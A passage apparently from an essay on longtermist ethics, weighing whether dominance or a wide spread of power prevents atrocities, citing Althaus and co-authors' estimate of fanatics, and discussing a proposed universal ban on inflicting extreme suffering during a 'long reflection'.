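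The same reader then blamed atrocities on imbalances of power more than on fanaticism. The reply was that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant, were unusually peaceful. He cited Western colonialism in response, and added that even a benevolent ruler's values may drift, so it is safer to spread power widely than to look for good rulers. One period of 25 years is weak evidence that dominance brings peace, and a dominant power can do more harm if its values are bad. If nobody can tell in advance which leaders would improve on reflection, dividing power at least limits the damage from guessing wrong.

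A long reflection would face the problem on a larger scale. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, roughly 6 to 12 percent of humanity, could be called fanatics. They base this on polls about religious law and political violence, many of them more than ten years old. The usual argument for including everyone is that more viewpoints make it easier to find the truth, and that people who still disagree can trade. Someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about wisdom could share a society that has plenty of both, but no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews.

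Excluding fanatics from the long reflection would mean deciding who they are before it starts, so the reflection itself could not settle that question. Althaus and his co-authors therefore put more weight on limiting what anyone may do than on excluding people. They propose a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any being that does not consent to it. A single prohibition leaves less room for error than the list of rights that Yudkowsky refused to write, and it would let fanatics take part without anyone having to predict what they would come to value.
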